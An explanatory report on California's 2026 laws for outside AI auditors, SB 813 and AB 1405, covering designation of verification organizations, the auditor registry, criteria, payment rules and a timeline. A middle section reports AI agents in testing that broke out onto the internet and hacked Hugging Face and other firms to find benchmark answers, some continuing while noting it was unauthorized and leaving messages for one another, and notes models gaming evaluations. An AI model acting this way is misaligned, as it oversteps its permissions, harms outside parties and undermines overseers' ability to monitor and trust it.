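# California's 2026 laws on third-party AI auditors: SB 813 and AB 1405

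## What did California enact, and what is an AI audit?

An AI audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the company behind it, meets a stated requirement. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about outside AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, wrote Senate Bill 813 (SB 813). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, wrote Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405).

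SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to work out how to recognize "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. GovOps has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending or dropping them, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

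AB 1405 requires GovOps to open a public AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Registered auditors must also follow rules on independence, reporting and record-keeping, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives in full.

Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor. SB 813 has an express clause to that effect, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, wrote of California's "new audit requirements", which is true only in the sense that auditors now face requirements. GovBuddy's summary of SB 813, printed above the correct text, describes a state AI commission. Legislators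 removed that commission before the bill passed, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

### Who checks whom

The company being assessed is called the auditee. Auditors classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the auditee. In a first-party assessment, a company checks itself, as when a developer's safety team tests its own model. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a stake in the deal, usually a customer, such as a bank that tests a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is neither the seller nor the buyer and, in principle, has no stake in the result.

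The tests may be identical in all three cases, but the incentive to report a bad result differs. *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 1 July 2026, recounts an example from the airline industry. American Airlines began using a computer program to book flights in the 1960s and extended it to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit then found that American's own flights came up first in any search, even when they were longer or cost more. When asked about this in a congressional investigation, the airline's president replied that the preferential display was the reason for building the system. American's staff presumably knew how their program ranked flights, but they had no reason to tell anyone.

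The statutes use "third party" in a slightly confusing way. AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as one who assesses an AI system or model "on behalf of a third party". The term usually refers to the auditor, but here it means whoever the auditor works for. That can evidently be the auditee, since AB 1405 lets an auditor accept reasonable pay for the audit.

### Compliance audits and capability evaluations

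Both laws define a covered AI audit as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. This is a compliance audit, and it is easy to confuse with a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do.

Suppose a developer's published safety framework promises that, before every release, staff will test whether the new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon and a named executive will read the results. A compliance auditor asks for the test logs, checks that they match the version of the model that was released, compares their dates with the launch date, and interviews the executive. The auditor may never use the model. An evaluator, by contrast, gets access to the model and runs new tests on it, regardless of what the company promised.

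An audit that checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised doesn't establish whether its model is safe. A developer can pass even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything, or fail for skipping tests even if its model is harmless. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Passing such an audit is therefore probably weaker evidence of safety than it was a few years ago, unless someone also judges the tests.

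SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of whether a developer followed its framework is, on a natural reading, a covered AI audit under AB 1405. A group that only runs new tests on models, and does not judge whether the company's controls satisfy the law, would seem to fall outside the definition. IVOs could do both kinds of work. SB 813 defines them by their expertise in assessing risk, and Newsom, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), asked GovOps to look into placing them inside AI labs for "periodic audits and evaluations".

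### Assurance and attestation

Some of the vocabulary comes from accounting. Assurance broadly means work by an independent professional that gives other people more confidence in a piece of information. Attestation is a formal kind of assurance. An accountant gathers evidence about something another party is responsible for, such as whether that party followed its own safety framework last year, and reports on it against stated criteria.

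The amount of scrutiny behind a company's outside attestation report can vary widely with the type of engagement. Under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), an "examination" ends in an opinion and gives a high level of assurance. A "review" takes less work and ends in a weaker statement, roughly that the accountant found nothing that needed material correction. The accountant can also carry out procedures agreed in advance and report the findings without giving an opinion. These differences matter in California because AB 1405 gives licensed accountants who follow the AICPA's standards a separate way to satisfy several of its rules.

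An auditor needs criteria to report against. A company's financial statements have to follow accounting rules that somebody else wrote, but far fewer outside criteria exist for AI. In an April 2025 analysis of AB 1405, which CalMatters reprints, legislative staff acknowledged that there was no consensus framework for conducting AI audits. They suggested that auditors could borrow methods from safety-critical industries, such as Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which sets out each claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting them. In the safety framework example, the developer also wrote the criteria itself, so an auditor could truthfully attest that the company had followed its framework even if the framework required very little.

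### Designation and registration

SB 813 and AB 1405 sort auditors differently. Under AB 1405, an auditor cannot sell covered AI audits from 2029 without a registration number from GovOps. To get one, the auditor pays an annual fee and submits its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, its credentials, a short description of its services, and its operating procedure. AB 1405 does not require auditors to pass an exam, and it does not require GovOps to assess their competence before registering them.

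Designation under SB 813 is a judgment of quality. GovOps is to consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. SB 813 does not require auditors to be designated in order to do business. Similarly, every hospital needs a license, but only some are designated as trauma centers. The parallel is rough, because licensing requires far more of a hospital than AB 1405's registration requires of an auditor.

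Under AB 1405, GovOps must post a notice that registration is not a state endorsement of the auditor. The equivalent notice under SB 813 disclaims endorsement of any AI system or model but does not mention the IVOs. This makes sense because designating an IVO means vouching for its expertise.

### The agency in charge

GovOps is one of the large agencies that group California's departments under the governor. It includes the Department of Technology, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* notes, and departments that handle state purchasing, personnel and tax collection. Its secretary is Nick Maduros.

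GovOps is a somewhat unusual choice of agency for this work. California generally regulates professions through the Department of Consumer Affairs, whose Board of Accountancy licenses accountants, while GovOps mostly manages the state government's own operations. Under the two laws, GovOps will write criteria and designate IVOs, run the registry, and collect reports of misconduct by auditors, which it may investigate. It can remove an auditor from the registry or refer a case to the Attorney General. GovOps will oversee the auditors, but neither law gives it the job of auditing or testing AI models itself.

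### Who assessed AI developers before

AI developers have mostly checked their own models. Large companies have in-house teams that test models before release, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts were still voluntary when they wrote in February 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of the practices by law, including California through SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace first published, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies some power to verify their claims.

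Few organizations outside the AI companies tested their models. Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterpart in the US Department of Commerce, tested some models before release by agreement with the developers. A few research groups did too, such as METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior. Under such agreements, the developer largely decides who gets access, what they can see and for how long.

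Journalists and users did some of the best-known auditing work without any agreement with the companies involved. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending, scored Black defendants as riskier than white ones even after accounting for prior crimes, age and later offenses. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo-cropping favored white faces and women's faces.

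[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo-cropping favored white faces over Black ones and women over men, which Twitter later confirmed."]

A commercial market did exist for a different product, audits of the software that employers use in hiring. New York City passed a law requiring these audits in 2021, and firms such as Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl grew up largely as a result, according to the 2025 staff analysis in CalMatters. The staff also cited a KPMG survey in which 80% of business leaders expected third-party review to become an integral part of ethical AI practice. KPMG sells audits, so the figure warrants some skepticism. New York's experience seems the better guide to demand, and customers there bought audits because the law required them.

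Some developers had asked for outside testing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2024 that it expected the law to require third-party testing eventually. It said nobody yet knew what standards to test against, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party for the models that use the most computing power.

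### Dates

McNerney and Bauer-Kahan introduced their bills on the same day, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) and LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025). A committee held AB 1405 on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and the bill did not move again until 2026. Nine days after signing both bills, Newsom issued an executive order that gives GovOps earlier deadlines, but the ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029. If GovOps keeps to the new timetable, the registry will be open for 13 months before auditors must register. The last entry for 2026 comes from the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

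| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | McNerney introduces SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan introduces AB 1405 |
| 30 August 2026 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes to SB 813, 37 votes to 0, and so passes it |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs both bills |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom issues Executive Order N-9-26 |
| 18 November 2026 | The state publishes recommendations for mandatory oversight |
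| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 May 2027 | Executive order's deadline for the IVO criteria and procedures |
| 1 December 2027 | Executive order's deadline for opening the registry |
| 1 January 2028 | SB 813's own deadline for the IVO criteria and procedures |
| 1 January 2029 | AB 1405's own deadline for the registry; the ban on unregistered auditors begins |

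## Why were the bills signed in September 2026?

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. The incident was not the main reason for the laws, although at the signing he and McNerney both alluded to recent events. Both bills were already 17 months old when OpenAI made its disclosure, and the Legislature had to pass them by the end of August or they would fail. The incident probably explains some of the hurry and much of the governor's tone.

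### The Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a model that can take actions on a computer, such as running programs or visiting websites. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Developers run such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be, normally in an isolated environment so that the model's actions don't affect the outside world. OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to the models it sells.

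According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out onto the internet and then into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company. They were stuck on a set of 898 test problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and they went looking for the answers elsewhere. Some noted in their written reasoning that this was probably unauthorized but continued anyway, while a few declined to take part.

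OpenAI had warnings as early as late May, when an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of those messages, and the tests resumed after repairs. The agents broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company knew then that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose model was behind it.

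OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July. Its staff connected this to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed the incident publicly the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the break-in and published an account of it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate calls for some caution, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitoring. An outside auditor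 could find a gap like this without any hacking skill, using only a list of the company's internal tests that showed which ones it monitored.

The known harm was limited. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. When it published its account, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

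Hugging Face was not the only company affected. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that its agents had reached more outside services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It paused part of its training work, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

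Most of this information comes from the two companies, and each had a reputation to protect. OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it is unflattering, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behavior on the same day.

### Other disclosures, and what the politicians said

Similar incidents at other companies soon became public. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic reviewed the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta confirmed a similar case in August, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). A case at Google became public in September, according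 to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Also in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026).

Newsom's statement on signing the bills was fairly general. In remarks quoted by Fox-Sowell, he said, "The concerns raised in recent incidents reinforce what California has long recognized," and called for meaningful safeguards on a promising technology. He also asked the federal government to pass national rules.

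Sen. Jerry McNerney was blunter, saying in his office's press release that "just this week" people had learned that the most powerful AI systems, combined with agents, "pose real threats to humanity". He didn't name an event. The Hugging Face incident had been public since July, so he presumably meant something newer, perhaps Anthropic's latest disclosure or Coxon's resignation.

Newsom was more specific nine days later, when he wrote in California's Executive Order N-9-26 that his recent actions had come "against the backdrop of revelations" about AI agents hacking other companies and about people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI products. "Backdrop" seems about right, because it doesn't imply that the revelations caused the laws.

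### Did the incident produce the laws?

The break-in cannot have prompted the bills, which McNerney and Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. The Senate first passed SB 813 in January 2026, six months before the break-in. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had finished their analysis of the bill by 1 July, almost three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

McNerney gives SB 813 a different origin, saying it puts into law a main recommendation of the governor's panel of AI experts. But the panel published its report in June 2025, four months after he introduced the bill. The panel had been working since 2024, so he may have known what it was likely to recommend, and he could have amended the bill to match.

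The legislative calendar explains the timing of the final vote. California's Legislature works in two-year sessions, and an ordinary bill dies if it has not passed by 31 August of the second year. The Senate took its last vote on SB 813 on 30 August 2026. That was only four days after OpenAI published its full report, but legislators vote on a great many bills in the last days of every session. They could also have heard about the incident before the report came out, since many of the details were already public, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

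(One website makes the coincidence look closer than it was. GovBuddy dates the last action on SB 813, its entry into the statute book, to 26 August, the very day of OpenAI's report. The list of actions further down the same page has the correct date, 9 September.)

The text of SB 813, which is better evidence than its timing, suggests that legislators did not write it in response to the incident. It has no provisions on containing agents, monitoring internal tests or warning the victims of a break-in, all of which one would expect in such a response. Its criteria for IVOs concern AI systems or models "in operation", an awkward description of an unreleased research model in a company's internal test. AB 1405 regulates the conduct of auditors, who had no part in the incident. Newsom's order of 18 September fits the summer's events much better, because he used it to ask for advice on making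 companies report loss-of-control incidents.

SB 813 reached Newsom at 4 p.m. on 8 September, and he signed it the next day, although California law gave him until 30 September to decide. He evidently wanted to be seen acting quickly, and the summer's news gave him an obvious reason.

It is harder to tell whether the incident affected the votes. The Senate's final vote was 37 to 0, and few politicians would have wanted to oppose AI oversight that August. But SB 813 imposes no obligations on developers, and the Senate had already passed an earlier version before the incident. The news may have helped AB 1405 somewhat more, since that bill had stalled in committee in August 2025. This is only a possibility, because the legislative record rarely shows why a bill advanced.

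Newsom would probably have signed both bills without the incident, though perhaps later in the month and with less talk of danger. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he vetoed a broader bill on frontier AI (the most advanced models) in 2024 because it would have applied strict standards based on a model's size, without enough regard to whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. That objection does not apply to these two laws, which set no standards for models. He had also signed SB 53 in 2025, which requires considerably more of developers.

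### The rest of the week

The auditor bills were among 15 technology bills that Newsom signed in two days. He signed 13 of the 15, meant to protect children from technology, on 10 September at a children's museum in Sausalito, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). The number of bills suggests a planned program of signings. That slightly weakens the evidence from speed, since his staff may have picked the date for SB 813 to fit the schedule.

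On 9 September, the day he signed the auditor bills, Newsom introduced AskCA, an AI assistant that helps people find state and local services. Users start from a life event, such as finding a job or recovering from a disaster, and do not need to know which department to ask. The idea came from the state's response to the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. AskCA was still a prototype, and the state invited adult residents to sign up as testers.

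The state's Office of Data and Innovation built AskCA's knowledge base with Anthropic's Claude, according to *Government, made easier* (Governor of California, 2026). Anthropic also gives the state strategic and technical advice, and the California Department of Technology helped with security.

Most of the announced safeguards concern accuracy. Experts across state government help shape the answers, which are supposed to rest on verified sources. U.S. Digital Response, a group that works with volunteers, designed tests of whether AskCA draws on genuine government sources and answers correctly. Stanford's RegLab helps measure AskCA's performance. Early research and testing involved more than 140 wildfire survivors and recovery leaders, a dozen job seekers and over 100 other users.

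These are sensible checks, but they are not a third-party audit, because the organizations behind them are partners in the project.

The state first used AskCA's technology live in a tool on its jobs website that matches a person's résumé to state jobs. The tool does not store personal information or require an account, according to *Newsom Unveils AskCA, AI Assistant to Help Californians Navigate State Services* (2026). The governor's office later added that each visit starts a new session and carries nothing over from the last. The tool had drawn about 21,500 clicks by 19 October, according to *Newsom Launches AI Tool to Match Californians' Skills With State Jobs* (2026).

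Newsom presented AskCA as the result of an executive order he had issued in March and did not connect it to the auditor laws, so the shared date looks like a coincidence.

### Does either law cover the state's own AI?

In the March order, *Executive Order N-5-26*, Newsom gave GovOps and its departments 120 days to develop a pilot service organized around life events, which became AskCA, and to give state employees access to vetted AI tools. By September employees were testing Poppy, an assistant the state had developed itself. State and local agencies could also buy Claude at half price under a deal Maxwell described in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (2026).

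In the order, Newsom also asked two departments to recommend new certifications for AI vendors that want state contracts. A vendor would "attest to and explain" its safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Fox-Sowell wrote that the state was requiring vendors to address these risks, but Newsom only asked for recommendations. The word "attest" can also mislead here, because the vendor would be vouching for itself, without an independent accountant.

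Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires state departments to submit their AI tools, such as AskCA, Poppy and Claude, to an outside audit. The duties the bills give GovOps concern auditors. An older law requires the Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, which is much less than an audit. If a department hired an outside firm to check whether AskCA's controls satisfied state law, that firm would presumably have to be on the registry from 2029, like any other seller of covered AI audits.

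This gives GovOps some conflict of interest. It will decide which auditors the state recognizes as fit to assess companies such as Anthropic, while its own departments buy Anthropic's product and take the company's advice. The conflict would be greater if GovOps audited the developers itself, but SB 813's conflict-of-interest rules apply to the auditors and not to the agency that chooses them.

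## How will the state choose independent verification organizations under SB 813?

GovOps will choose IVOs by judging applications against criteria it has not yet written. SB 813 lists what those criteria must take into account, mostly in general terms. The final text, which GovBuddy reprints, has fewer than 1,700 words and occupies sections 8898 to 8898.4 of the Government Code.

Larkfield Lab, a hypothetical applicant, is a nonprofit in Oakland. Its 12 staff, mostly doctors and programmers, test whether chatbots give patients dangerous medical advice. Foundations provide two thirds of its money, and the rest comes from companies that pay it to test their chatbots.

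### Who can be an IVO

An IVO must be an AI auditor. An auditor can be a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation, so Larkfield's legal form does not disqualify it.

An auditor's narrow specialty is probably not a reason to reject it. SB 813 defines AI broadly enough to include a prescription chatbot, a program that ranks job applicants and the largest frontier models, and few auditors could competently assess all of these. GovOps may want to limit each designation to a particular field, although SB 813 doesn't provide for that.

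A bigger difficulty is that Larkfield only tests chatbots. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which check whether a company's controls satisfy state law. Larkfield has never conducted one, so the definition, read literally, excludes it. But section 8898.4 does not require an independent verification organization to audit compliance with state law "in order to register with the agency".

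"Register" here almost certainly means "obtain a designation". The marked-up texts in CalMatters show that the version of 24 August 2026 referred to "registered" IVOs. Two days later, legislators changed the word to "designated" elsewhere in the bill but seem to have missed this clause. The clause would be nearly pointless if groups like Larkfield could not apply, so they probably can, and GovOps could clarify this in the application requirements.

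### Who helps write the criteria

The criteria are due by 1 January 2028, or by 1 May 2027 under the State of California's executive order. To write them, GovOps must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also report the groups' findings to the Legislature.

SB 813 gives no reason for requiring the groups to include competitors. Presumably legislators did not want one company's way of testing to become the state's model, and its rivals would have good reason to object to that. But the rivals also share an interest in lenient assessors, and safety experts are the only other required members. SB 813 does not set the size of the groups, the balance between engineers and safety experts, or a date for the report.

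Beyond the working groups, GovOps must consult "as appropriate" with any of a long list of others, including auditors, universities, startups, labor and consumer groups, and standards bodies. It must also review existing standards for auditing and AI and align its own criteria with them as far as practicable. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill, wanted a firmer commitment. In a letter to McNerney on 25 August, it argued that California should build on international standards and accreditation, and noted that one international committee had already published more than 20 AI-related standards. GovOps may use these standards but does not have to adopt any.

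The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether an earlier version of the bill would require the state to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, under which agencies normally announce proposed rules and take public comments before adopting them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the question. Committee staff suggested writing the act into the bill, but the final text doesn't mention it. Larkfield, a lab of 12 people, is unlikely to get a seat in a working group, so a public comment period may be its best chance to influence the criteria.

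### What an applicant submits

Once GovOps has published its requirements, Larkfield can put together an application. SB 813 requires four things:

- the qualifications that show it is competent to be an IVO;
- enough information to address each of GovOps's criteria;
- the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use;
- any documents GovOps needs to check that the application is accurate.

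Larkfield would send its staff's résumés and a list of past projects. To explain its methods, it might describe a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) made up of 600 common patient questions, a guide its doctors use to mark the answers, and a metric, such as the share of answers that could put a patient in the hospital. It might attach two old test reports so that GovOps can check whether it uses these methods in practice.

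Each applicant proposes its own test rather than using one set by the state, and GovOps decides whether the applicant is good enough. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, considers this the design's main strength. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that the approach keeps pace with technology "instead of freezing a single test into law". This is a fair point, since a chatbot test written in 2024 would be of little use today.

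SB 813 relies heavily on GovOps's judgment. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the bill creates requirements to ensure that IVOs "use credible methodologies". The statute requires applicants to disclose their methods and show that they can identify the methods behind an assessment, but, as the Business Software Alliance complained, it contains no test of whether a method is sound. GovOps could add one, because the statute's criteria are only a minimum. For example, it could ask applicants to show that two doctors marking the same answers usually agree.

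Applicants may be able to reuse existing work, because GovOps must try to avoid duplicate requirements, in part by accepting reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar" purposes. If Larkfield were already accredited as a testing laboratory, it could presumably submit that paperwork instead of starting again. SB 813 doesn't set an application fee, which helps a small nonprofit, but it also doesn't appropriate any money for reviewing applications.

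### The criteria

GovOps must consider "at a minimum" whether an applicant meets four criteria.

**Risk assessment.** An applicant must be able to assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify the metrics and methodologies behind the assessment. Under the more demanding version that legislators considered in July, the state would also have considered whether an IVO could identify foreseeable misuse, verify that a system's level of risk was "appropriate" for its purpose, and determine whether the system needed monitoring after its release. Under the enacted text, Larkfield has to show that it can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice and explain how it did so, but not that it can decide whether three dangerous answers in a thousand is acceptable. Clients can still ask an IVO for that judgment, but GovOps may designate IVOs that have never had to make one.

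**Expertise.** The applicant must employ "or otherwise engage" people with sufficient technical expertise, so Larkfield could hire a cardiologist by the day. SB 813 does not define "sufficient". The Business Software Alliance objected that applicants need no minimum experience, record of comparable work, recognized accreditation or independent validation of their methods. The objection was made the day before the final amendments, but it still applies because they only added a duty to submit qualifications and supporting documents.

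How serious the objection is depends on the requirements GovOps sets. The alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products IVOs might assess, and the accounting firm EY, which could meet a requirement for long experience more easily than Larkfield. The alliance also argued that AI auditing was too immature for a state scheme. If that is right, a strict experience requirement would exclude most of the people who know how to test the newest systems. But a designation would be worth very little if anyone with a few programmers could obtain it, and SB 813 allows GovOps to set requirements that low.

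**Conflicts of interest.** The applicant must identify and manage potential conflicts and make sure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment. "Manage" is weaker than "avoid", so Larkfield might not have to remove a board chair who owns shares in a chatbot company. But it would need a rule that keeps the chair out of any assessment of that company, and probably of its close competitors.

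**Independence.** The applicant must have no "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses or that party's affiliates. It must also be free from that party's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, with contractual safeguards where appropriate. Larkfield would have to remove any contract term that lets a client approve the report before it is final. If it ran all its tests on computers lent by one chatbot company, it would struggle to show that it could assess that company independently.

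Legislators loosened this last criterion on 26 August. The text of 24 August had ruled out "financial, operational, or management dependence" in its definition of an IVO. The amendment dropped the word "financial" and moved the rest to the list of matters for GovOps to consider. An evaluator whose only income was one developer's fees would have had great difficulty qualifying under the earlier wording. Under the enacted text, GovOps has to consider whether the relationship affects the evaluator's judgment, which is much harder to establish from an application than financial dependence.

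SB 813 is also a little vague about whether GovOps must reject an applicant that meets only three of the four criteria. GovOps must "consider" whether an applicant meets "all" of them, but that wording does not usually require an agency to reject applicants that fall short. GovOps will probably make all four mandatory, since it would have trouble defending a decision to designate an auditor that is not independent.

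### How an IVO may be paid

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but may not accept terms that make payment, or its amount, depend on the result. For example, Larkfield can accept $200,000 to test a company's chatbot if the fee is the same whatever the outcome. It must refuse $150,000 with a $50,000 bonus for a favorable report, or a contract that lets the company withhold the last installment if the chatbot does badly. It can charge more for a longer test, because the fee still doesn't depend on the result.

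"Reasonable market rates" will be hard to apply at first because hardly any market exists yet. The phrase seems aimed at overpayment, which could be a disguised bribe. It is less clear whether Larkfield could test a chatbot at half price or accept a client's gift of computing time. GovOps would probably handle these cases under the conflict-of-interest criterion. The payment rule covers only money from the party being assessed, so it doesn't restrict foundation grants.

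The rule applies to payment terms, so it does not cover a client's unspoken hint that a favorable report will lead to more work. The later discussion of audit costs addresses the larger question of whether an auditor that depends on repeat business can be independent.

### What designation changes

GovOps might decide on Larkfield's application within weeks, or not for a year, because SB 813 sets no time limit for deciding on applications. It sets a deadline for the criteria but none for the first designation, and the executive order doesn't add one. No sentence in the statute expressly orders GovOps to designate anyone, but the duty is implied, because the application requirements would otherwise serve no purpose. SB 813 also provides no appeal for rejected applicants and no expiry date for designations. GovOps has to publish its criteria online but doesn't have to publish a list of the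 IVOs it has chosen, though it will probably publish one.

If GovOps approves Larkfield's application, Larkfield can present itself as an organization with recognized expertise, but it gains no power over anyone. A chatbot company can decline to hire it, since section 8898.4 lets companies go without an IVO or an audit. A company that does hire Larkfield can still refuse to show it the model's safety settings or records of past complaints, unless their contract requires that access. Larkfield's best way to press for access is to turn down the job.

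GovOps will not test the chatbot itself or repeat Larkfield's work, so a model can't pass or fail under the statute. The company also can't claim that California has approved its chatbot, because the statute disclaims endorsement. It could truthfully advertise that "a state-designated organization" tested the chatbot, but many customers would take that as approval. The Business Software Alliance warned that designation alone can convey credibility to customers and courts.

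### The yearly report

Each IVO must report once a year to GovOps and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after GovOps designates it.

The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methodologies, and describe any changes to its governance or funding that bear on conflicts of interest or independence. It must also include any changes to the information in the IVO's application. Suppose that in its first year Larkfield replaces 200 of its questions and a chatbot company starts to provide a third of its budget. Larkfield would have to report both changes. It would not have to name its clients, say how many assessments it did, or disclose any results, even if it had found a chatbot that regularly recommended fatal doses.

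An IVO may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Larkfield would want to keep its test questions private, because a company that saw them could train its chatbot to answer those particular questions well. Larkfield could argue that the questions are a trade secret. If it redacted them, it would have to describe in any published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it could without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

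The redaction rule covers the documents an IVO provides to meet the reporting requirement, and GovOps is one of the recipients. On a plain reading, Larkfield could therefore withhold the questions from GovOps as well as from the public. SB 813 does not specify who, if anyone, can demand to see the originals during those five years.

### Losing the designation

By the same deadline as the criteria, GovOps must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must allow it to consider six grounds:

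- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, in audit reports or in required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

Legislators added cybersecurity only in late August. The addition is sensible because an assessor that examines several developers' systems collects information about the weaknesses of each, which makes it an attractive target for hackers.

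None of the grounds leads automatically to removal. If someone stole a laptop containing a client's unpublished test results from Larkfield's office, GovOps could consider whether Larkfield had encrypted the disk and warned the client promptly, and might then do nothing. SB 813 provides for no fines, so the harshest penalty is loss of the designation. Larkfield could keep testing chatbots without the designation, but it would need to be on AB 1405's registry to sell covered AI audits from 2029.

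GovOps may have trouble learning of misconduct, because the only regular information SB 813 requires from an IVO is a yearly report that the IVO writes itself.

### Audits as evidence in court

The final provision of SB 813 covers lawsuits over harm caused by AI. If an audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter", the fact that it took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Legislators added an early form of this rule in July 2026. The rule protects developers much less than a 2025 version, which would have given them a legal presumption of reasonable care if their product was certified.

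Suppose that in 2029 a chatbot tells a man he can safely take two drugs together, and he ends up in the hospital. He sues the chatbot's company for negligence, so he must show that it failed to take reasonable care. A year earlier, the company had paid Larkfield to audit its safety controls. Larkfield had started offering such audits by then, and it followed a standard that GovOps had identified.

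The company will offer the audit as evidence that it was careful. Under SB 813, the man's lawyers can't object that the audit is irrelevant. But they can attack its value by showing, for instance, that the company replaced the underlying model after Larkfield's visit, or that Larkfield never looked at how the company checks for drug interactions. The jury can accept that the audit was honest and thorough and still find the company negligent.

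The man may even want the jury to hear about the audit. SB 813 makes it relevant that an audit took place, whether or not the company did well. If Larkfield had warned that the chatbot handled drug interactions badly and the company changed nothing, the audit would show that the company knew of the danger. This gives companies some reason to act on an auditor's findings, and perhaps also a reason not to request an audit they expect to go badly.

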